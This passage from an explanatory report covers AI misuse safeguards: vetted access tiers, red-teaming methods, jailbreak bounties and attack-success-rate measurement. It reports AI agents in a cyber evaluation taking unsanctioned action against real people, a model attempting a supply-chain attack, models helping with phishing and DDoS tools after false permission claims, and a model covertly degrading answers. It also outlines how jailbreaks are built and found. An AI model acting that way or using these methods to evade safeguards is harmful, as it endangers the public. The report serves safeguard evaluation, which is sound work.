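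Users can allow for a weaker answer only if they know they have received one. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it handled requests flagged by its classifiers for building advanced AI systems differently from other flagged requests, deliberately making the model's answers worse without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers found this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. Anthropic estimated that the practice would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

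The security argument for secrecy is that attackers who see a block know their attempt failed and can try another. But harmless users can't appeal against a decision they don't know about, and may rely on a deliberately wrong answer. The critics included people who usually support safety measures. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised within about a day and made the intervention visible, but warned that users might see more mistaken blocks as a result. Such requests now go to Opus 5, and users see a notice.

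Switching models complicates testing even when the switch is visible. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model on every task in ProgramBench, a programming test. A score reported under Fable's name would have measured the weaker model.

### Fable, Mythos and tiers of access

Anthropic sells the model behind Fable under a second name, Mythos, with fewer safeguards and only to vetted customers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives one direct comparison of the two, a test of scientific work on which Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. On most work, then, the safeguards make little difference. For cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic reports results only for Mythos.

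At first Anthropic chose the customers itself, mostly companies that defend important software. In October 2026 it opened three tiers to applicants. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the tiers, which cover much of the high-risk dual-use work that Fable blocks.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
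| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 |

Every tier still prohibits some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Approval covers only an organisation's own systems, and work for clients needs a separate application. A firm's staff may use the model and deliver a finished report, but the firm can't yet sell a product that lets customers prompt the model themselves. Such a product could let one approved company pass its access on to thousands of people nobody had checked.

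OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Its Blue tier applies to a named person or service on a specific product, and OpenAI requires separate approval for the specialist models in the Red tier.

### Is vetting fair, private and secure?

Vetting lets a developer treat a professional tester and a criminal differently. Without it, either defenders lose useful help or attackers gain it.

Letting AI companies choose who gets access to the models they sell also gives a few of them a lot of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to an earlier Mythos model. A security firm without access may find fewer flaws than a competitor that has it, however good its staff are.

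Anthropic's published criteria make this somewhat fairer by offering several ways to qualify. For example, a small testing firm without formal accreditation can qualify with certified staff and a recent client reference. But the criteria still leave plenty of discretion. In an October version of the programme's rules, Anthropic said it takes a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and that it considers whether a government could compel access. These security concerns are reasonable, but an honest company can do little about the country it operates in.

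Applicants also need a way to challenge mistakes. In *["Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success]*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained of failing verification, and support replied that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days.

Vetted access reduces privacy for the people being vetted and their clients. Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic also keeps prompts and answers from Mythos models for 30 days by default. For a security team, those records could include flaws that nobody has fixed yet, which would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic says it logs every time a person looks at the data and that it doesn't train models on it. It is also preparing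 a system that would run automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Some customers with an existing exemption can already avoid retention, though Anthropic then has less material for investigating misuse.

Vetting a person doesn't help if someone else is using their account. An approved account is a better target than an ordinary one because it has weaker safeguards, and a thief who has it may not need a jailbreak. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to use a second login factor and to replace API keys, the passwords that software uses, at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will ban long-lived keys in that tier and require login methods that resist phishing. The higher tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls. OpenAI's Daybreak requirements for individuals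 include hardware security keys.

These controls make theft harder but do little to stop an approved employee from misusing their access. The GovAI report recommends pairing trusted access with extra oversight wherever a developer relaxes the model's own restrictions. The need for this oversight is the best argument for retaining data, so the privacy and security objections can't both be fully met. Vetted access still seems better than the alternatives for the most dangerous work, provided the rules are public and applicants can contest a refusal.

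### How defaults weaken or change

A deployer can weaken the defaults through the system prompt, without touching a safety setting. Google's sample code for its filters includes a system prompt that tells Gemini to be as mean as possible, then asks for five disrespectful remarks to make to the universe after stubbing a toe. The harassment filter gives the answer a medium probability of being harmful and blocks it. The sample uses the strictest threshold, but the next strictest would also have blocked the answer. With the filters off, as they are by default, the user would have received it. A deployer should therefore revisit the filters when it gives its assistant an edgy personality.

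Fine-tuning can do more damage, since a small set of examples may remove a model's refusals. Filters outside the model keep working after fine-tuning, but only if they were already on.

Settings can also override each other. On Microsoft's platform, an agent (a system that uses tools to carry out tasks) inherits the filters of its underlying model unless the deployer assigns it a set of its own. That set replaces the model's completely, so a deployer who means to add a filter might remove several without realizing it. For example, if the new set covers violence in the user's messages and the final answer but leaves out tools, the platform won't check for violence in what the agent sends to a tool or gets back.

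A supplier can also change the default. At one stage, Google's default was a medium threshold on older Gemini models and no blocking on newer ones. A deployer that had never set a threshold could therefore lose its filters by changing the model's name in one line of code. One example in Google's current cloud documentation still marks the medium threshold as the default, although the same document gives the default as off.

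A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026, its new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic announced the change, but a deployer that missed the announcement would have seen only that its product had started to fail. Users complain when a filter becomes stricter but are unlikely to report that one has become weaker, and the first people to notice may be those trying to bypass it.

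Deployers can avoid some of this by setting every threshold explicitly, even when they want the default. Microsoft suggests sending a test prompt that should trigger the filter, which would also expose the mistake that its confusing labels cause. Larger organisations can use policies that Microsoft provides to set minimum controls across all their deployments, so that one team can't switch off a filter the rest of the company relies on.

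## Testing with attackers before release

Red-teaming means testing a system by having people or programs try to break its safeguards. A developer can easily check whether its model refuses a list of dangerous questions, but an attacker who gets a refusal will try something else. Red-teamers do the same. When they test a model before release, the developer can fix the weaknesses they find before anyone uses them to cause harm.

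UK AISI's February 2025 post *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence that they are good enough, plans how to reassess them, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The paper behind the post, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions for developers to answer. Red-teaming can supply much of the evidence, but only if the developer runs it carefully.

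### From a claim to a decision

The procedure starts with a claim that a test could prove wrong. UK AISI suggests turning company rules into requirements, so a ban on using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. It also recommends that developers state which attackers they have in mind. No system is likely to prevent all misuse, so a useful claim also includes how much attacker effort the safeguards should withstand. Anthropic, for example, expected Fable 5's cyber classifiers to hold up for several days of continuous attack by top experts.

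The developer then freezes the version to test, including the model, the system prompt, the classifiers and their thresholds, and the software that connects them. A test of the classifiers alone would have missed the fault that gave users up to 128 extra tokens in an early version of Anthropic's system, because that fault was in the connecting software. The developer should also record which safeguards are off during the test. Account bans usually have to be off because red-teamers would otherwise soon lose their accounts.

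Next, the developer chooses the testers and decides what access they get. The developer might let them automate their attempts, restart a blocked conversation or see how the classifiers score each message. Testers with more access usually find more weaknesses in the same time, but the extra access makes the test less like a real attack.

The target requests should be ones the model is able to complete, because otherwise it may fail through lack of skill rather than because of its safeguards. Anthropic designed its cyber tasks for Fable 5 so that models at the level of Opus 4.6 could usually complete them, and a failure would therefore suggest that the safeguards had worked. The grading rule should state how detailed an answer must be to count as a success and how many targets one technique must work on to count as universal. The developer should write this rule before testing starts, because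 it may be tempted to explain away a successful attack that embarrasses it.

A developer should decide in advance how much effort to put into testing, because one that stops as soon as the results look good will nearly always get good results. It should also record every attempt, including the failures, and the time each tester spent. A report that testers found no jailbreak means little unless readers know how many people looked and for how long. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, and recommends that companies standardise how they report these tests.

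When testers succeed, the developer fixes the weakness and tests again. The new test should include variations of the successful prompt, because a small change may get past the fix. It should also include harmless requests, because a hasty fix can block more of them, as Anthropic's response to the Amazon report did.

UK AISI recommends that developers write down their justification for releasing a system, share it with outsiders who can criticise it, and possibly publish a redacted version. Its paper *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The argument has to connect test results to real harm. If experts needed 40 hours to find a jailbreak, a developer might argue that its monitoring would catch most attackers before then, but it would also need evidence that the monitoring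 works. Developers should decide before testing which results would delay the release, because a company with a launch date has a strong incentive to treat a bad result as something to fix later.

### Anthropic's public challenge in 2025

In a week-long public challenge in February 2025, 339 participants attacked Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers for about 3,700 hours in total, using more than 300,000 chats. Two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

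Four participants passed all eight questions, each finishing in the last two days of the test, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. Another came close to one but had to supply parts of the final answer and rework the technique for some of the other questions. Anthropic decided that the remaining two hadn't met its rules for a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

A shorter or smaller test could have produced a much more reassuring result. A five-day contest would have ended with no successes. A contest with 50 of the participants, chosen at random, would have left out the winner of the universal prize about 85% of the time.

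In Anthropic's earlier invited programme, none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak of the prototype classifiers in two months, despite a reward of up to $15,000. This doesn't conflict with the result of the public challenge, because the prototype blocked far more harmless traffic than the version used there, and participants had to get answers to ten questions instead of eight.

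The challenge also exposed problems with automatic grading. Anthropic had Claude compare each answer with one from a model without safeguards and judge whether they shared enough detail. Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimated that a better set-up would have changed 0.26% of the grades. This error rate is low, but only four people succeeded, so a few wrong grades could have changed the outcome. Anthropic therefore regraded the submissions of two participants who had got stuck on the last question.

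### How long AISI needs to break a system

AISI has broken every system it has tested, so *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on this work, measured progress by how long the team needed to break a system. Between two systems released six months apart, both tested for biological misuse, that time rose roughly 40-fold, from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

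Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the times vary almost as much for other reasons. Davies reported that jailbreaking took about 30 minutes on some companies' recent models and about five hours on others. On one model, it took around five hours for biological requests but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer that concentrates on biology could therefore honestly report a strong result while other kinds of misuse remain easy.

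Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, and much less to models becoming smarter. In a public contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan, a company that organises red-teaming, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack (R² = 0.097). A developer can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak, so it has to test each release.

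Davies calls the time needed to find a jailbreak a "pretty rough metric". It depends on how skilled the testers are and which techniques they already know. AISI's methods also improved over the two years, so the 40-fold rise may understate how much the safeguards improved. But a jailbreak that took seven hours to find may take someone else only minutes to copy.

AISI's latest timings come from its test of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, which Anthropic published in June 2026. Within a few hours, AISI had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but it couldn't reliably get the model to complete a long attack. AISI warned against comparing these times with those from its other tests, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods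 to agents. The new times therefore don't show whether the earlier rise has continued.

### Who tested Fable 5 before its release

Several other groups attacked Fable 5's cyber safeguards before launch, but most of them tested Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards instead of Fable 5.

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short cyber tasks |
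| Public bounty run with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bounty run with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least 10 days | Exploited one Firefox vulnerability and completed some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
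| 10a Labs | Probably Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | Failed to produce ransomware |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | Completed no tasks, but found inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No help with harmful single requests |
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions and parts of longer attacks |

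In-house teams know how the safeguards work and can test every draft. They may also share the designers' blind spots, and they work for a company that wants to launch. Anthropic's team tested by hand and also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals. When a safeguard blocked the attacker, it could go back a few steps or start again. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7, 57% on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5.

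Automated testing is useful for comparisons like this because a developer can repeat it cheaply on each version, but a program may only try variations on ideas its builders already had. That limit may be easing. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an automated method, announced in February 2026, that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs spent about five days applying that method to Fable-like safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, though it obtained some answers to single questions.

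Paid experts can spend days on one difficult problem, which is how Trajectory Labs got a model to exploit the Firefox vulnerability. They usually cover fewer tasks, and 10a Labs worked on only one. A public bounty attracts people with many approaches, but how hard they try depends on the prize and their chance of winning it. Fable 5's private bounty was so difficult that Anthropic began paying participants by the hour to keep them interested. Bounty participants also couldn't use the API or go back after a block, which put them at a disadvantage to a real attacker who could do both.

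Government testers can compare systems from different companies, and developers may give them information they wouldn't give the public. Anthropic has given British and American government red-teamers direct access to its classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. The company also found that testers discovered more complex weaknesses when they worked with it over a long period than they would in a single evaluation. But government testers often get little time before a launch.

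Whether Fable 5 met Anthropic's claim of several days depends on what counts as a break. AISI got answers to single questions within a few hours, but the safeguards still prevented reliable, complete attacks when Anthropic released the model, before AISI had finished testing. Anthropic had good evidence that the safeguards were hard to break, but it didn't know how much longer the most successful team would need.

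Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and third parties had spent thousands of hours red-teaming the models without finding a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's detailed account of the cyber tests doesn't list the US government among the testers. After the June suspension, according to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

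These tests still didn't prevent the suspension. Anthropic's target tasks included writing ransomware and compromising systems, whereas the Amazon researchers got the model to identify vulnerabilities, which Anthropic considered a borderline case. Even good testing can miss behaviour that later alarms a government. A developer should therefore also test requests near the edge of what it blocks, and agree with officials beforehand which successful attacks would matter. Anthropic has since promised designated government partners early access to any new model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards.

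### False claims of permission

Many people who misuse models don't need the ingenious jailbreaks that red-teamers tend to look for. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, published a study of real attackers' prompt logs. Coding assistants and similar tools save these logs on the user's computer, and Talos collected them from attackers who had made mistakes. Most of the time, the attackers simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated attempts to disguise requests.

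In one case, a user wanted to send "account update" emails to millions of people. The model objected that the recipients might not have accounts and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The user then claimed that the recipients were former members of an old service. The model accepted this without evidence and invented an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise.

In another case, a user who claimed to be testing the defences of a home network got a model to build tools for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to resist as signs of the real purpose emerged, including nearly 2,000 Android televisions that the user seemed to control, but by then it had supplied the basic tools. Testers should therefore grade everything the model provides during a conversation, because it may give harmful help before it refuses.

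Some models, however, requested written authorisation or a link to an official bug-bounty programme, although repeating the words "bug bounty" was sometimes enough to make them comply. Talos doesn't report how often such claims worked, and its sample would exclude attackers careful enough to leave no logs. The study therefore can't provide a success rate for any particular model, but it shows that every test should include plain lies.

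Testers can include false claims of permission by sending each harmful request twice, once alone and once with such a claim. If a model complies with 2% of the plain requests but 30% of those with the claim, its safeguards depend heavily on users telling the truth. For Fable 5, the claim should make no difference to high-risk security work, because Anthropic intends to block that work for everyone. Testers of products meant to help professionals should also include truthful claims. Talos also found what looked like a legitimate researcher working within the written limits of a bug-bounty programme, and a safeguard that blocks every request mentioning permission would block that person.

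### How test results mislead

Testing with a fixed set of attacks can make safeguards look much stronger than they are. The unnamed partner in the table tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5's final safeguards, and none obtained help with harmful requests. AISI got past the same safeguards within hours by developing a new attack. A developer that tests only known jailbreaks learns whether it has closed old gaps, but very little about how the system will fare against someone who adapts. Single-prompt tests have a similar problem. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) describes tests of 15 models in which attacks over several turns succeeded more often than single prompts and produced a different ranking of the models.

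Weak testers also make a system look safer than it is, and using many of them doesn't necessarily correct this. AISI's small team got further in about two days than the public bounty did in roughly 1,000 hours, though the bounty's restrictions explain some of the difference. A report should describe the testers' experience and access as well as their hours.

Test results for one version may not apply to another. Of the roughly 102,000 bounty attempts before Fable 5's launch, only about 2% targeted Fable 5. The rest targeted Opus 4.8, which needed its own probe, trained on its activations. AISI has noted that a more capable model can be easier to attack if its defences don't improve with it, for instance when it understands an encoding that a weaker monitor can't read. Tests on Opus 4.8 may therefore have overstated how well the safeguards would protect Fable 5. But small changes can also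 help the defender. Trajectory Labs developed its Firefox jailbreak on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version.

Models need to be tested with their safeguards off as well as on, because the results with them off show what an attacker would gain by breaking through. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis from FAR.AI, found that two older models, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, each complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests. A test of refusals alone would have rated them about equally safe. But on questions about hazardous chemistry that didn't trigger refusals, o1 scored 70% to 75% and Gemini about 45%, so a jailbreak of o1 would probably have been more useful to an attacker.

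Anthropic reported results for the model behind Fable 5 with its safeguards off and on. With them off, the model exploited more than half of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to run code of its choice. With them on, and with nobody trying to evade them, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. A developer that saw only the number of flagged runs might not consider how much useful work the model had done before the first flag.

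Testing a model without safeguards can put people outside the test at risk. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply-chain attack, and has since tightened the security of its tests. Developers therefore need to isolate a model from real systems before they switch off its safeguards for a test.

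## Measuring jailbreak resistance and comparing models

Testers usually measure jailbreak resistance by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets real help from the model. If testers send 200 harmful requests using one technique and get real help with 30, the rate is 15%. The result depends heavily on which requests the testers choose, how they grade the answers and how many attempts they make, so two honest teams can report very different rates for the same model.

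### What changes an attack success rate

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison of leading models, shows how much the choice of requests matters. The researchers used two sets of 180 requests. Requests in one set make a harmful aim obvious, while those in the other ask for technical details that are dangerous in themselves, without mentioning an aim. The researchers first sent every request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 helped at least once with 15 of the technical requests but with none of the openly harmful ones. A tester who used only the openly harmful set would have wrongly concluded that Grok 4.5 gives dangerous help only when jailbroken.

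More attempts also raise the rate. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported in November 2026 that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of breaking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Over 50 independent attempts, those chances would be about 51% and 95%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a safeguard that blocks an approach once will often block it again, but a low rate per attempt can still give a persistent attacker a good chance of success. In Gray Swan's public contest that month, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, yet 26% of the 4,508 participants broke at least one model.

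Testers also have to decide what counts as real help. Timm and colleagues had an AI model score each answer from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied, how relevant it was, and how much of an expected list of harmful details it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it scored at least 0.75 on the first two and 0.5 on the third. Lowering any of these thresholds would raise the success rate even if the tested model behaved the same.

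### The AI Security Leaderboard

An attack success rate usually measures one technique, but an attacker can choose among many. FAR.AI therefore tried to measure how hard it is to find a technique that works reliably. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online communities. They adapted most of them because companies tend to patch the exact prompts that are widely circulated. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The researchers generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

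The 360 requests cover chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks, with 72 requests in each domain. Running every combination on every request against four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so the researchers tested in three stages. They judged each combination separately for each model and domain.

| Stage | Requests in the domain | Successes needed |
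|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54, or 75% |

The short first stage eliminates few good techniques. With a perfect grader, a combination that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of getting at least four successes out of eight, while one that works on 20% has about a 6% chance. A combination that passed the third stage in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak of that model.

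| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three quarters of the combinations the expert picked were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. But both searches had the most success in the same domains (rank correlation 0.93), so random search is a good guide to where a model is weak, even though it understates how weak the model is.

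A newer model isn't always safer. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, and none were for the newer Grok 4.5. However, random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 overall.

Biology was the only domain in which neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak. It was also the domain in which their services most often rejected requests before the model began to answer. Without a jailbreak, both services rejected more than 80% of biology requests this way, but no requests about explosives or cyberattacks. This fits the view that checks outside the model add protection, though a model can also do well with few such rejections. GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks in chemistry, where OpenAI's service rejected fewer than 3% of requests before the model answered and the model had to refuse the rest.

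FAR.AI's public summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates one result. It reports that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. But $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and none of the jailbreaks found for Grok 4.5 met the threshold in biology.

The researchers tested these models in June and July 2026, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2. Gray Swan's November figures put OpenAI's newest model ahead of Google's, and FAR.AI's figures ranked their predecessors in the same order, but nobody can convert a chance per attempt into the cost of a universal jailbreak. Results can also change without a new release. SecureBio reports in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that models' scores on its biology test vary from day to day, and takes this as evidence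 that companies keep adjusting the safeguards around them. A comparison should therefore give the testing dates as well as the model names.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

To check the automated grader, five FAR.AI red-teamers labelled 600 responses by hand. Two people labelled a fifth of the sample independently and mostly agreed (Cohen's κ = 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). After the team re-examined every response on which the grader and the human label differed, they found that the grader had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

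These error rates make it possible to estimate the true success rate. If t is the true rate, m the share of real successes missed and f the share of failures wrongly counted, then:

observed rate = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

Solving for t gives:

t = (observed rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

For an observed rate of 40%, the estimated true rate is (0.40 − 0.023) / (1 − 0.236 − 0.023) = 0.377 / 0.741, or about 51%. The error rates are also estimates, and putting the ends of their 95% intervals into the formula gives true rates from about 46% to 56%.

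The leaderboard counts a technique as universal if its observed success rate is at least 75%. After the same correction, assuming average grader errors, that corresponds to a true rate of about 98%, so the leaderboard probably misses many techniques that work on three quarters of requests.

The problem is worst in biology, where the grader missed a third of real successes. At that rate, a technique that worked on every biology request would typically score about 67% and fail. The grader can't have missed this many successes with every technique, because the researchers found universal biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.3. But the grader's errors, along with the companies' filters, may help explain why the researchers found none for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

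For well-defended models, the grader's false alarms matter more than its misses. The grader flagged two of 100 sampled responses from GPT-5.5 as successes, and the human reviewers rejected both. A reported success rate of 2% on such a model could mean that no attack worked, so when there are only a few apparent successes, testers should read all of them themselves.

The correction also assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes on every model. FAR.AI checked the grader on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but the check left out three of the four models in the main comparison. The red-teamers also weren't weapons specialists. Because the team reviewed only disagreements between the grader and the first human labeller, it would have missed any mistake they shared.

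### From no successes to a minimum cost

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is what FAR.AI spent on the model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one but must know that it is reliable, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who tries combinations in random order. This attacker tests each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. The remaining combinations get a longer test, for a total of 103 requests each. This gives the attacker an 80% chance of accepting a combination that works 85% of the time and a 5% chance of accepting one that works exactly 75% of the time.

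The expected cost is:

cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (N/W) × R

Here c is the average price of one request, s is the share of combinations that survive the short test, and N is the number of combinations FAR.AI tried. W is the sum of the combinations' chances of passing both tests, so it is roughly the number that work. R corrects for near-duplicates, because ten minor variations on one idea expose fewer weaknesses than ten different ideas. It is 1 if the working combinations are all distinct and rises as they overlap.

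For example, suppose a request costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations survive the short test, and 20 in 1,000 work. The attacker sends an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per combination and must try 50 combinations on average. The expected cost of the search is $43.75 without duplicates, or $87.50 if overlap makes R equal to 2.

In the four domains where the researchers found universal jailbreaks, this method gives costs of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two methods rank the models in the same order but can rank domains differently. Cyberattacks are the cheapest domain for Grok 4.5 by average spending, at $24 per jailbreak, but the most expensive of those four by the second method, at $206. This may be because many of its cyber jailbreaks were variations on the same idea.

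For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers had no successes to count. That doesn't mean the success rate is zero. If a fraction p of all combinations worked, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random trials would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

With 95% confidence, at most about 0.3% of combinations work. This limit comes from the rule of three, which sets it at about 3 divided by the number of trials. In a pool of more than 100 million combinations, 0.3% would still be over 300,000 working jailbreaks.

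With no successes, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues instead set W to −ln(0.05), or about 3, because testers who should expect three successes have only a 5% chance of finding none. For 1,000 combinations, N/W is then about 334, the average number the attacker would have to try. The researchers report a resulting minimum cost of $14,200.

That figure is a minimum for the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend less. If 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would have about a one in ten chance of finding one within the first 35 tries. The minimum also depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. If it had tried 2,000 random combinations and still found nothing, the formula would have given about twice the cost for the same model.

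Timm and colleagues also give the same cost estimate, $14,200, for all 12 pairs of model and domain without a universal jailbreak, including Grok 4.5 in biology, even though the formula includes each model's price per request. The estimate therefore can't show whether Fable 5 is better protected than GPT-5.6 Sol. The large gap between those two models and the other two is much better supported, because it persisted when the researchers varied the assumptions behind the estimate.

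### What passing the test means

FAR.AI based its Minimal Standard for Safeguards on the same attacks. In version 1.0, FAR.AI asks developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of these kinds reliably obtains usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends layered defences for meeting the standard. Other companies already run defences that stop these attacks, so failing the standard is good evidence that a developer's safeguards are inadequate. Passing is much weaker evidence of safety, because the standard leaves out the strongest attacks.

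All the attacks in the test are static. Some send a second message after the model's first answer, but the researchers wrote these messages in advance. They left out adaptive attacks, which search against a live model, because these are too expensive to repeat across so many combinations and requests. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an adaptive attack that automatically searches for text to get past a classifier. On 25 harmful biology requests, the attack evaded Anthropic's classifier 92% to 100% of the time on three Claude models older than Fable 5.

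The costs apply to someone who already has FAR.AI's software. Building a similar tool would cost more, although most of the components are public. The formula also leaves out the cost of replacing banned accounts. An attacker who tests 334 combinations on at least eight requests each will send about 2,700 harmful requests, which the company may notice. Timm and colleagues regard the figures as a way to compare models, not as estimates of what a particular attacker would pay.

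The researchers also did not measure how often the safeguards block harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Fable 5's service rejected all 360 harmful requests before the model began to answer, but at launch it also blocked almost all biology requests. Anyone choosing a model should consider its over-refusal rate as well as its leaderboard rank.

FAR.AI tested four closed models, but an attacker could choose a model with weaker safeguards than any of them. Struppek and colleagues had already shown that simple attacks worked on almost every harmful request to the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro. FAR.AI argues that an attacker who fails with one model will try another, so weak safeguards on one model undermine strong safeguards on the rest. That is true only if the less protected model can do what the attacker needs, and the leaderboard doesn't measure capability.

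### Do jailbroken answers work?

Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but they did not check whether the answers were accurate or would help someone more than existing tools. They built the list of expected details for each request from the answers of a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so any errors in those answers could have affected the grading.

They argue that this matters less for strong models, citing a study by Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic. Zhu and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology, and measured how much accuracy models lost. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, with maximum reasoning, lost only 7.7%. Much of the difference came from jailbreaks that disguise a request in code, which stronger models are better at deciphering.

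Jailbreaks sharply reduced the accuracy of the older Claude Opus 4, but newer models may lose much less. The automated attack that evaded Anthropic's classifier reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. A developer therefore can't assume that the jailbreaks hardest to block will also make a model's answers much less accurate.

Losses may be larger on longer tasks. They were larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40% on average. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of phrasing the questions and kept the best result, so a novice who couldn't tell good answers from bad ones would probably get less out of the same model.

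### Measures that answer other questions

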